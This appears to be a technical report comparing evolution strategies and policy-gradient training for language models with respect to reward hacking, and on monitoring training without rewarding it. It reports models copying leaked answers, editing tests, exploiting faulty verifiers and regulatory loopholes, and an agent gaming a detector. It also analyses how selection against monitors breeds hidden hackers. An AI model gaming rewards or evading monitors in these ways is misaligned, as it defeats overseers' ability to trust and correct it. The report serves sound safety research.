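The largest recent examples come from language models trained with gradient methods. In an early run of *Maco-RL* (2026), models learned to look for copies of the correct code that the designers had accidentally left in the environment, for example in old package files. This happened in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of programming tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward. The reward depended on the finished code, and the copied code was correct, so a more thorough test would not have caught the copying. The researchers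 removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files from tampering. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a related safeguard that restores the original tests before grading, so a model gains nothing by editing them.

Checking the environments in advance helps but may not be enough. *Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before the run and still had to make 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during it. Some environments revealed the names of hidden tests, and others contained the answer in the code's history. Some fixes dealt with broken tasks, such as problems with no description, so not all 305 closed loopholes.

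A flawed reward can also affect behaviour outside the task. Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a frontier-scale language model with reinforcement learning on 80 environments they had identified as vulnerable to reward hacking. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the model misbehaved in situations very different from those environments. Yet it appeared about as well aligned as before on the developer's automated audit and many of the developer's standard alignment tests. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose exploitable environments, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. They also used gradient training, and an evolution strategy might produce different behaviour from the same rewards.

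### Which part is measured worse

The programming tasks in *SimHack* (2026) give a program an intermediate reward of 0.5 points if it compiles and a final-result reward of 3 points if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check with a loophole. In one version, the task description says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can write its own version, which the weaker check runs. A wrong program with a test that always passes earns 3.5 points, the same as a correct program. The compilation bonus is hard to fake and too small to outweigh the final-result reward. Removing it would still leave the two programs tied, at 3 points each, because the flaw is in the final-result reward.

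*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its responses, an easy reward to earn. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting level. Accuracy improved by 0.172 per unit of extra reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 when the reward also depended on the answer. The study also found reward hacking under outcome-only rewards.

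Dividing the final result into parts can cause the same problems as a bonus, even if every part concerns the finished answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models to give medical advice with a reward that summed scores for separate criteria. Coverage of the listed items rose by 5 points, but the appropriateness of the advice fell by 28 points, to less than half its level before training. The decline showed up only on criteria that the researchers had left out of the reward.

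Neither type of reward is safer in general. Removing an intermediate reward without changing how the final result is measured removes any exploit that depends on that reward, but also any protection it provided. For example, a joint penalty countered unrealistic jumps in Pagliuca and colleagues' humanoid.

An outcome reward is probably safer for a mathematical construction that a program can check exactly, as long as the search can't tamper with the checker or find a leaked answer. Reliable checks on particular steps may be safer for medical advice, where a final score can rise while the advice gets worse. These judgements rest on the exploitation condition and on individual cases. To test them in an evolutionary search, an experiment would have to add known errors to the final score in some runs and to the intermediate reward in others, while keeping everything else the same.

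## Whether evolution strategies hack rewards less than policy gradients

A flawed reward does harm only once a policy exploits the flaw, and Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies (ES) find such exploits less readily than policy gradient methods do. Their evidence comes from one small experiment, and ES has exploited flawed rewards elsewhere, so the claim can't hold for every kind of hack.

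### Rewarding a model for short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model to answer questions briefly, using only two prompts. One asked for the sum of 3 and 5. The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The reward depended on the length of the answer and ignored its meaning. For the sum, "8" would earn full marks, but so would "#", which is just as short. (The listed answer to the penguin question is "No", although the premises imply "Yes", but only its length mattered.)

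ES and GRPO each generated 30 responses per prompt at each of 1,000 updates. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting with four random seeds and tested the models on eight other simple questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week.

In most of the GRPO settings, they also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty was a coefficient β times the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For a trained model P and the original model Q, it is

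KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

summing over the possible next tokens x. It is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the original model begins its reply with "8" half the time and with "Let" the other half, and training raises the probability of "8" to 90%. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

The table gives the average reward and KL divergence for each setting, with standard deviations across runs.

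| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

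Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols when the penalty was small or absent. Larger penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking from ES at similar levels of reward, even though it had no penalty. With σ = 0.0015, ES reached about the same reward as the best GRPO setting and moved about half as far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

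The averages exclude every model that hacked the reward, so the first two rows cover only the GRPO runs that didn't, and the last column is the only direct evidence about hacking. This exclusion may be why GRPO has its lowest KL divergence with no penalty, where one would expect the highest.

That evidence is thin, because the two ES settings in the table cover eight runs. If ES had a 20% chance of hacking the reward in each run, there would be about a 17% chance of seeing no hacking in all eight. Qiu and colleagues also describe the hacks as nonsensical symbols in place of words. By that description, a model that answered every question with a short but wrong word would not count as hacking, although it would exploit the same flaw.

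ES did give more consistent rewards than GRPO. Qiu and colleagues say that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times as high, but this figure matches the largest GRPO value in the table divided by the smallest ES value (0.062/0.004). The ratio of the average standard deviations is about nine.

### From fewer nonsense answers to safer models

The second version of the paper uses stronger GRPO baselines, but not in the conciseness experiment. In their ICML abstract, Qiu and colleagues still say that one advantage of ES is that it is less susceptible to reward hacking, and their conference poster marks reward hacking in the same two GRPO settings.

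An impact statement in the second version makes the broader claim that language models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. The conciseness experiment did not test guardrails. The claim seems to depend on the assumption that a method which changes the model's behaviour less on one task will also preserve the rest of its behaviour.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* gives reasons to doubt that evolution strategies (ES) hack rewards less than policy gradients. Hoy, Wang and Pan trained a 4B Qwen model on four tasks in turn, using either ES or the policy-gradient method GRPO, with no KL penalty for either. On Countdown, the first task, ES changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, with KL divergences of 0.21 and 0.38. But training on mathematics then changed its answers to chemistry questions far more under ES, with a KL divergence of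 0.62, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the change on other tasks was 53% as large as the change on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely between runs.

The effect on general ability was mixed. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 percentage points and GRPO lost 1.3. Neither test measures ethical behaviour, but the results show that a small change on the trained task does not guarantee small changes elsewhere.

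### Why averaging might discourage hacks

Qiu and colleagues explain the result mainly by what ES optimises. A policy gradient method improves one set of parameters θ, while ES improves the average score of a cloud of variants around θ:

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε) over random perturbations ε.

If a hack works only for very precise parameters, most nearby variants will fail and the average score across them will be low. An honest solution that still works after small changes will keep a high average. Qiu and colleagues argue that a hacked solution usually lacks good solutions around it, so ES is less likely to move toward it.

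A one-dimensional example makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the reward has two separate Gaussian bumps, where the width w of each is its standard deviation. Averaging over Gaussian noise of size σ turns a bump of height h into a wider one with height

h · w / √(w² + σ²).

Suppose the hack is a narrow peak of height 10 and width 0.1, and the intended solution is a broad hill of height 2 and width 3.

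| σ | Narrow peak after averaging | Broad hill after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Without noise, the hack scores five times as much as the honest solution. At σ = 1, it scores about half as much, because most variants miss the peak.

With more parameters, averaging can have a much stronger effect. If a peak is ten times as wide as σ, noise in one direction lowers it by only 0.5%. If the reward falls away the same way in 1,000 independent directions, the average is 0.995^1000 of the peak, a drop of about 99%. The same calculation applies to an honest solution, which has an advantage only if it tolerates noise better than the hack does.

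Policy gradient methods also average over noise, because they sample each token at random. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this smooths the reward to some extent but argue that it doesn't necessarily make the reward smooth with respect to the parameters. They present smoothing as a hypothesis and say that direct evidence for it "still needs to be obtained".

### Whether the noise is large enough to matter

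One objection is that ES only estimates a gradient and follows it, as a policy gradient method does. As σ approaches zero, the variants become almost identical to the parent, and their average reward J(θ) approaches the parent's own reward. If both methods follow the gradient of the same reward, there is little reason to expect one to hack it less.

The usual reply is that σ isn't zero. It is only about 0.001 per parameter in these experiments, but each perturbation changes billions of parameters at once. Hoy, Wang and Pan used σ = 0.0015 on a model with about 4 billion parameters, which gives each perturbation a length of roughly 0.0015 × √4,000,000,000, or 95. GRPO moved the same model a total distance of only 1.00 during its Countdown training, about 1/95 of the distance between a single ES variant and its parent.

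Most of that distance may be in directions that hardly affect the answers. But Dailey and colleagues found that variants scored well below their parent late in training, so the noise was large enough to make the variants' average score differ from the parent's.

The objection also assumes that both methods would be optimizing the same reward at small σ. But Qiu and colleagues' ES variants always chose the most likely token, and a very small parameter change usually leaves every choice the same, so the reward is flat at most points. In the small-noise limit, ES would have no gradient to follow, while GRPO could still follow gradual changes in the probability of each response. ES works here because its noise is large enough to change some of the answers.

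### Whether hacks are narrow

A stronger objection is that even if ES prefers broad regions, hacks need not be narrow. The reward does not distinguish hacks from other high-scoring policies. Whether a policy is a hack depends on what the designer wanted, which need not be related to how sensitive the policy is to small changes in its parameters.

If the hack is broad and the honest solution is narrow, averaging increases the hack's advantage. With the two widths in the example swapped, the hack has height 10 and width 3, and the honest solution has height 2 and width 0.1. At σ = 1, averaging lowers the hack's height to 9.5 and the honest solution's to 0.2, so the hack's advantage grows from a factor of 5 to nearly 50.

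The robots that stood still to collect an upright bonus may be a case of this kind. A robot can hold many poses, and a small change to one stable pose often gives another. Walking needs coordinated movements, so a small change is more likely to make the robot fall. Milano and Nolfi found that robots trained with ES stood still on tasks where PPO did better with the bonus. If ES generally resisted hacking, we would expect the opposite. ES also exploited the scoring bug in Q*bert, even though the exploit failed in most games.

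If a model has only just begun to prefer a nonsense answer such as "#" to ordinary words, a random change to the model may restore the words. But if training has made the model answer every question with "#", that habit might survive larger changes than a correct answer would. Qiu and colleagues' results fit the first possibility but don't establish it.

### Averaging can also make a hack easier to find

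Another difficulty is that averaging widens a narrow peak as well as lowering it, so a search can detect the peak from further away. At σ = 1, the peak in the example widens from 0.1 to about 1.0.

In this example, the narrow peak is at position 0, the parent at position 1 and the centre of the broad hill at position 4. The parent is ten peak widths from the peak, so the unaveraged reward has practically no slope towards the peak. A method that follows the unaveraged slope therefore climbs the hill. With σ = 1, some of the variants that ES samples land on the peak and earn high scores. In the averaged reward, the peak contributes a slope of 0.60 towards itself and the hill contributes 0.36 in the opposite direction, so on average ES moves towards the peak, which is the hack.

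In this example, the parent settles about 0.4 from the peak. Around 7% of its variants land within 0.1 of the peak, but the parent gets almost none of the peak's reward. A designer who deployed the parent might therefore never see the hack, even though variants that hacked the reward had directed the training. If the parent had started at position 2, ES would have climbed the hill.

The example uses one dimension and a large σ, so it doesn't predict what happens in a language model. It does show that whether ES settles on a hack depends on the starting point as well as the hack's average score, because ES climbs from where it is and doesn't compare all the bumps at once.

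### Measuring the reward around a hacked model

A fairly simple experiment could test whether hacks are narrow. A researcher could take models that had learned to answer with nonsense and models that had learned to give short, correct answers, add random noise of several sizes σ to each model's parameters, and plot its average length reward against σ. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the average should fall faster for the hacked models.

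The GRPO runs with β = 0 or 0.01 would supply both kinds of model, trained on the same prompts. Another test would be to continue training a hacked model with ES. If averaging disfavors the hack, ES should tend to move the model away from it, at least when its variants can reach a better region.

Hoy, Wang and Pan made a related measurement without hacked models. They moved the original model along the direction in which each method had changed it. Accuracy rose within a very short distance along the GRPO direction, then fell quickly once the model passed its trained position. It improved more gradually along the ES direction, over a much longer distance. This fits the idea that ES relies on broader regions. However, accuracy did not drop seriously at the points they tested on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions. The two methods had reached different parts of the same connected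 region, and both had learned the tasks.

### The role of random words

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the difference may come from how the methods choose tokens, apart from any effect of averaging over parameters. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it may occasionally produce a nonsensical symbol, receive a high reward for it and make the symbol more likely. If the original model gives such a symbol a 1% probability, GRPO has a 26% chance of producing it at least once in 30 independent responses. An ES variant that always chooses the most likely token will produce the symbol only if the perturbation makes it the most likely.

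The conciseness experiment can't separate this explanation from the smoothing argument, because ES and GRPO differed in both respects. Running ES with randomly sampled tokens would help. If it then produced nonsense, the way tokens were chosen would explain at least part of its earlier success.

This explanation applies best to hacks that need only one or two unusual tokens. Random actions can also prevent hacks that require a robot to stand still.

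### Evolving plans that exploit regulations

A larger study, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), compared a policy gradient method with evolutionary search on loopholes in rules. Of the 72 simulated environments built for the study, 32 reconstruct real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes, 20 contain loopholes planted in invented institutions, and 20 retell those invented cases in fictional worlds.

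In one environment, the model earns points for getting a traveller to a destination cheaply. It can exploit the rules by booking a cheaper ticket to somewhere further away, with a connection at the real destination, and having the traveller leave there. The model writes a plan in ordinary language, and a second language model works out the consequences and the score. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the simulation adds a rule to close it.

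Liu and colleagues trained a 30B Qwen model with Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO from the Countdown comparison. For the evolutionary baseline, they adapted EvoPrompt, a method for improving prompts, to evolve the plans themselves. The algorithm picks two high-scoring plans, has a language model combine and alter them, and keeps the best plans in the population, without changing the model's parameters. Both methods could try 60 plans per environment, and so could a simpler baseline in which the untrained model wrote all its plans without feedback.

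The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Environments | Plans without feedback | Evolved plans | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regulations | 53.8 | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| Invented institutions | 44.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Fictional worlds | 60.6 | 59.5 | 52.1 |

Evolution found fewer loopholes than Dr. GRPO in the real regulations, about as many in the invented institutions and more in the fictional worlds. It therefore did not consistently protect against reward hacking. But in two of the three groups, it did no better than the untrained model without feedback, so selection may have added little.

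The evolved plans were also less realistic than Dr. GRPO's. For the real regulations, an automated judge rated their feasibility at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for Dr. GRPO, and the harm they would cause at 2.9, compared with 1.9. Liu and colleagues think the harm ratings were higher because the evolved plans relied on made-up institutional details. Some of these plans may have exploited the fact that the simulator accepts impossible plans, which would be a different kind of hack.

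These results provide little evidence about Qiu and colleagues' explanation, because the baseline keeps its best individual plans, like a genetic algorithm, and never averages over a neighbourhood of parameters. The results do show that a search can exploit a reward without using gradients or changing the model.

Liu and colleagues also trained the policy gradient model at different sampling temperatures in three of the real-regulation environments. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random. The model found on average 57% of the known loopholes at a temperature of 0.3, 70% at the normal temperature of 1, and 80% at 1.5. This agrees with the suggestion that random tokens help a policy gradient method discover hacks, but three environments are a small sample, and less randomness also restricts the search for honest solutions.

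A KL penalty made little difference. Across five penalty strengths, the model found 67% to 73% of the loopholes, compared with 70% without a penalty. The same kind of penalty had stopped the nonsense answers in the conciseness experiment, probably because the original model was very unlikely to write them. A plan that exploits a regulation can consist of ordinary, fluent sentences, so the original model may be quite likely to write one. So a low KL divergence under ES would not be good evidence that a model had avoided this sort of hack.

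### Programming tasks with known loopholes

Programming tasks would provide a clearer test. A researcher could leave a known flaw in the grading program, train the same model separately with ES and GRPO, and count the hacks with a second, reliable grader. A limited search for such tests of ES from 2026 found none.

Researchers have measured the GRPO side of this comparison by training with a faulty verifier. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports five runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), all starting from a model that already exploited the verifier. On average, the share of responses that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong answers therefore grew from 56.2% to 97.8% of accepted responses. A second starting model showed the same pattern, with correct responses falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

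Each run used only 320 responses, so GRPO needed very little training for the hack to become dominant. An ES update that tests 30 variants on two prompts would use 60 responses, so 320 responses would allow only five updates. A fair comparison would probably need longer runs for both methods. It should also compare them at equal reward, since a method that has barely learned anything may look resistant to hacking.

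The starting model also matters. In the first set of runs, about 39% of responses were wrong but accepted before GRPO training began, while 30.5% were correct. Averaging over ES variants would probably give little protection when the model already hacks this often, as with the robots that stood still. A second starting model that almost never hacks would show whether ES is slower to discover the loophole, which is closer to what Qiu and colleagues claim.

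## Monitoring intermediate behaviour without rewarding it

By the end of the verifier-error runs, the grader accepted almost every answer, but only about 2% of the answers were correct. A researcher who tracked only the score would have thought the runs had succeeded, but reading ten of the accepted answers would have exposed the problem.

Some designers therefore prefer to score only the final result and use a monitor (a person, program or model) to inspect behaviour during an episode and report on it. The designer reads the reports and can stop the run, repair the reward or the environment, and start again. The walking robot would earn points only for distance, but the designer would still record how long it stayed upright.

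Monitoring can also take less work than scoring. An evolutionary method that uses a judgement in the score needs that judgement for every variant, while a monitor can inspect a sample of episodes. But if the monitor's reports don't affect the score, they don't guide the search, so monitoring doesn't help with the bootstrap problem.

### Logging the parts of the score

The monitor that needs the least extra computation is a record of numbers the training program already calculates. In Eureka, GPT-4 reads such a record between rounds. This training report lists each component of the reward during training, along with the separate fitness score. Ma and colleagues call this feedback process "reward reflection".

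Suppose a robot earns 1 point per upright step and 1 point per metre. At first it lunges three metres and falls at step 100, for a total of 103 points. Later it stands still for 1,000 steps and gets 1,000 points. The total has risen almost tenfold, but anyone reading the log can see that the whole gain came from the upright bonus and that the distance fell from three metres to zero.

A log can't show a fault in something nobody measured. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with human feedback, GPT-4's first reward for a humanoid combined forward speed with penalties for using energy and for bending joints to their limits. The person then asked for a version that made the behaviour resemble forward running, which none of the first reward's components measured.

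A pure outcome reward has only one component to log, so the designer needs a second measure of success, such as a more careful grader that checks a small sample. Ma and colleagues used reward reflection to write better rewards, and their results don't show how often it would catch reward hacking. Eureka also isn't an example of monitoring alone, because the log influences the next reward.

### Mapping behaviour across a population

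Novelty search uses behaviour descriptors to choose policies, but they can also serve as a record of behaviour. *VINE* (Wang, Clune and Stanley, 2018) presents a visualisation tool from Uber AI Labs that shows how an agent's behaviour descriptors change over the generations. The tool works with evolution strategies and genetic algorithms.

If the descriptor is the robot's final position, a population that has learned to stand still appears as a tight cluster around the starting point. A designer could notice this even while the average score was rising. But a robot that walks out and comes back would appear in the same cluster, because the map shows only differences that the descriptor captures.

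The MAP-Elites grid can also track intermediate behaviour. The training algorithm would select policies on the final result alone, while a separate program filed a copy of each policy by its behaviour. The usual archive keeps only the best policy in each cell, so it would not show whether one policy or 500 had made the robot stand. Counting the policies that arrive in each cell would show this.

Wang and colleagues built VINE to help people explore and understand neuroevolution, a more modest aim than detecting reward hacking. Showing that VINE helps people detect reward hacking would require testing whether those who use its maps find more hacks than those who see only the scores.

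### Measuring distance from the starting model

A designer can track a language model's KL divergence from the original model, the measure used in the conciseness experiment, without subtracting it from the reward. A sudden rise shows that the model has started to answer differently, and the designer can detect it without defining a hack in advance.

How large the rise is depends on what the original model already did. Suppose a model ends up hacking in 10% of its responses and its other behaviour stays the same. If the original model hacked in one response in 10,000, the divergence is

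0.1 · ln(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.9999), or about 0.60.

If the original model already hacked in 5% of responses, the divergence is only about 0.02. The same amount of hacking therefore produces a divergence 29 times as large in the first case as in the second. Honest improvement also raises the divergence, so a designer can use it to decide when to inspect the model's behaviour, but not to identify what changed.

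### Reading actions and reasoning

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. For example, a copied answer may look identical to one the model worked out itself, but the reasoning may show where the answer came from.

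Even a good monitor needs a person to interpret its flags. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. One update of the Countdown experiment has 6,000 responses, so a hacking rate of 0.1% would produce six hacks. The monitor would flag about five of them and 60 honest responses, so only about one flag in 12 would mark a real hack. Changes in the number of flags from one update to the next may be more useful than any single flag, as long as the tasks stay similar.

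OpenAI also warns that this kind of monitoring may be fragile. Continued scaling or changes in the training procedure or data could make the reasoning less informative. To make such changes easier to track, OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added results to the system cards (the safety documents it publishes with its models) for o3, GPT-5 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking and GPT-5.4 thinking.

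In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly described a practice of hiding reasoning from its automated graders, and reportedly found that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. If a grader can't read the reasoning, it can't directly reward a model for reasoning that looks good. Monitorability could still fall, because scaling and new training data can also change how a model reasons. The finding may not apply to later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

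It is also hard to reliably keep reasoning away from graders. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which some graders could read the chain of thought (CoT). OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed. The review was external but not entirely independent, since the reviewer credits discussions with OpenAI staff.

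### Measuring which traits training favours

The monitors above show what a policy does at a given moment, but researchers also want to know why a behaviour is becoming more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. TSD is meant to find what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report that they verified the framework across reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

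A month earlier, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gave its own formula for how traits change. It compares language models with the foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. A language model's trait can likewise spread without being rewarded if it often occurs alongside something that is.

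Give each response a trait score s, for example 1 if it contains a hack and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s. Let ω be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The covariance is positive if the update makes responses with the trait more likely. The other term averages the changes in each response's trait score. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the response, because a response that contained a hack before the update still contains one afterward.

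This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. Lee Altenberg applied it to genetic algorithms in 1995. Suppose 10% of policies hack the reward and leave two copies each, while the rest leave one. The average is 1.1 copies, so ω is 2/1.1, or 1.82, for hackers and 0.91 for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.82 − 0.1, or 0.082, so the share of hackers rises from 10% to 18.2%.

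Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a 0.5B Qwen model trained with GRPO to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure how strongly the model followed suggestions, they gave it the same question twice, each time with a different wrong suggestion, and checked whether its answer changed to match.

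- When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test.
- When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end.

The paper's example question has four options, so a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. One that is right half the time is a useful shortcut for a model that struggles with arithmetic. The reward contained no error, but training on it still led the model to follow suggestions. A designer who looked only at accuracy in training would have missed this.

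In each condition, the formula estimated the final change to within 3.3 percentage points. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a 2B model's internal activity over 20 updates, and the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. To keep each feature's meaning fixed, they trained only the layers after the one they measured, a restriction they say may be impractical in realistic training.

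These close matches are less surprising given that the Price equation is true by algebra, so the experiments test whether sampled responses give accurate estimates of its terms. The calculation also needs the response probabilities after the update, so it can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting and say that forecasting would need further assumptions.

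### Checking the parent in an evolution strategy

In a genetic algorithm, the policies that survive and reproduce have themselves been scored, so a monitor can inspect their scored episodes. An evolution strategy (ES) scores only variants of a parent policy, but the designer will use the parent, which may never have run an episode during training.

A monitor that reads only the variants' episodes can therefore give a wrong picture of the parent, because some variants may exploit a loophole that the parent doesn't, or the parent may have learned a precise exploit that perturbations break. The variants' behaviour may be an especially poor guide to the parent's late in training, when most of them score below it. The designer has to run the parent separately, under the conditions in which people will use it. Qiu and colleagues' variants, for instance, always chose the most likely token, and a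 model that samples its tokens at random may use hacks that never appeared in training.

The number of test episodes limits what the designer can rule out. If the parent hacks in 1% of episodes, 100 episodes have a 63% chance of including at least one hack, and 300 have a 95% chance. If the monitor misses 10% of hacks, the chance that it flags at least one in 300 episodes falls to about 93%.

The variants can still give an early warning. Let Tₙ be the share of episodes in which variant n hacks. If this share changes roughly linearly with the parameters over the length of a perturbation, the update rule from the start of the report implies that the parent's share changes by

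ΔT ≈ (α/σ) · Cov(Zₙ, Tₙ),

where Zₙ is the variant's z-score, α the learning rate and σ the perturbation size. With α = 0.0005 and σ = 0.001, the factor α/σ is 0.5. Suppose the variants' hacking rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with their scores. The covariance is then 1 point, and the parent's hacking rate rises by about 0.5 points per update. Ten such updates would take it from 1% to 6%.

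This resembles the Price equation but is only an approximation, because a hack can appear suddenly at some distance from the parent. It also needs accurate measurements. With a true hacking rate of 10% and 200 episodes, chance adds an error of about 2.1 percentage points, as large as the spread in the example. If the same episodes supply both the score and the hacking rate, a lucky hack raises both and makes the covariance look larger than it is. Measuring the hacking rate on separate episodes avoids this.

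### Whether monitor reports may enter the score

Once a monitor has flagged a policy, it seems wasteful to let that policy reproduce. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for an undesirable trait:

r = r_task − λ · s.

Here s measures the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty. They did not test this penalty. Other researchers would keep the monitor out of the score, because including it makes the search favour any policy that the monitor misses. Redwood Research gives the general principle in its behavioral selection model, in which training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. When the score includes a penalty, avoiding a flag is one such behaviour.

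Suppose 10% of a large population of policies hacks the reward: 9% are visible hackers, which the monitor can recognise, and 1% are hidden hackers, which it always misses. Each hacker leaves twice as many offspring as an honest policy, and offspring behave like their parents. The table compares a search that removes every flagged policy before reproduction with one that does not use the monitor's reports in selection.

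| Generation | Hackers if flagged policies are removed | Alarms if flagged policies are removed | Hackers if reports are only read | Alarms if reports are only read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% after removal | 9% before removal | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 8% | 0% | 47% | 42% |
| 5 | 26% | 0% | 78% | 70% |
| 7 | 59% | 0% | 93% | 84% |

Removing the flagged policies leaves one hidden hacker for every 90 honest policies. The ratio doubles each generation, so after seven generations there are 128 hidden hackers for every 90 honest policies, or 59% of the population. The monitor raises no alarm after the initial round. If the designer reads the reports but removes no policies, hackers reach 47% of the population in three generations, but the monitor flags 42% of the population, so the designer has a clear reason to stop the run.

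At every generation in the table, though, removing flagged policies leaves fewer hackers, so removal is better over this period if the designer ignores the alarms or can't stop the run. The initial 9% is also a warning in both cases. Reading the reports without removing policies is better only if the designer acts on them, ideally well before generation 3.

### Random misses and inherited ones

The result depends most on the assumption that offspring inherit the ability to avoid detection. Suppose instead that the monitor misses each hacker at random 10% of the time, perhaps because it reads only some of the episodes. Selection then removes about 90% of the hackers in every generation, and reproduction only doubles the rest. Their share falls from 10% to 2.2% after one generation and 0.4% after two, so using the reports in selection works well in this case.

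If a monitor always misses a particular kind of hack, every descendant that uses the same hack also escapes. A monitor is likely to have both these consistent misses and random ones. A designer could look for random misses by checking the same policies several times. If the monitor catches a hacker on some checks but not on others, the misses are at least partly random. Finding hackers that it never catches requires another method, such as careful reading by a person.

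The example also assumes that hiding does not reduce the number of offspring a hacker leaves. If hidden hackers left only 1.2 times as many offspring as honest policies, they would make up about 4% of the population after seven generations instead of 59%. Real policies can also change type by mutation, and a monitor may flag honest ones by mistake.

Chance also matters in a small population. If each of 30 policies has a 1% chance of being a hidden hacker, the population has a 74% chance of containing none. Removal could then eliminate hacking until a mutation produced a hidden hacker. A population of 1,000 would almost certainly contain at least one from the start.

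ES has no offspring in this sense, but it has the same problem. If the algorithm gives flagged variants a low score, the parent moves towards high-scoring variants with no flag, some of which may be hacking the reward undetected.

Training against a monitor can teach a language model to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolutionary system of coding agents that modify their own code, one agent gamed a detector instead of fixing the fault that the detector was meant to find.

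A designer can use one monitor in selection and keep a second out of it. If the second monitor detected half of the hidden hackers in the example, it would flag about 29% of the population by generation 7. It would help much less if both monitors missed the same kinds of hacking, as two copies of the same language model might.

Stopping and restarting a run is also a form of selection. Suppose half of all runs produce a visible hack, 5% produce a hidden one and 45% are honest. A developer who discards every flagged run and keeps the first unflagged one has a 10% chance of keeping a hidden hack, twice the original rate. This selection is much weaker than removing policies every generation, because it doesn't build up within a run. Repairing the loophole before restarting makes both kinds of hack less likely.

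Leaving a monitor out of the score doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. If hard-to-read reasoning tends to come with correct answers, an outcome reward can make it more common, just as an outcome reward increased the influence of suggestions in Soubki and colleagues' experiment. The monitor would then become less useful even though no policy had gained anything by avoiding it.

### Paying for steps that an overseer approves

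In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) defend putting an overseer's judgement in the reward, provided that the overseer judges each step before its consequences are known. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner uses a discount factor of zero.

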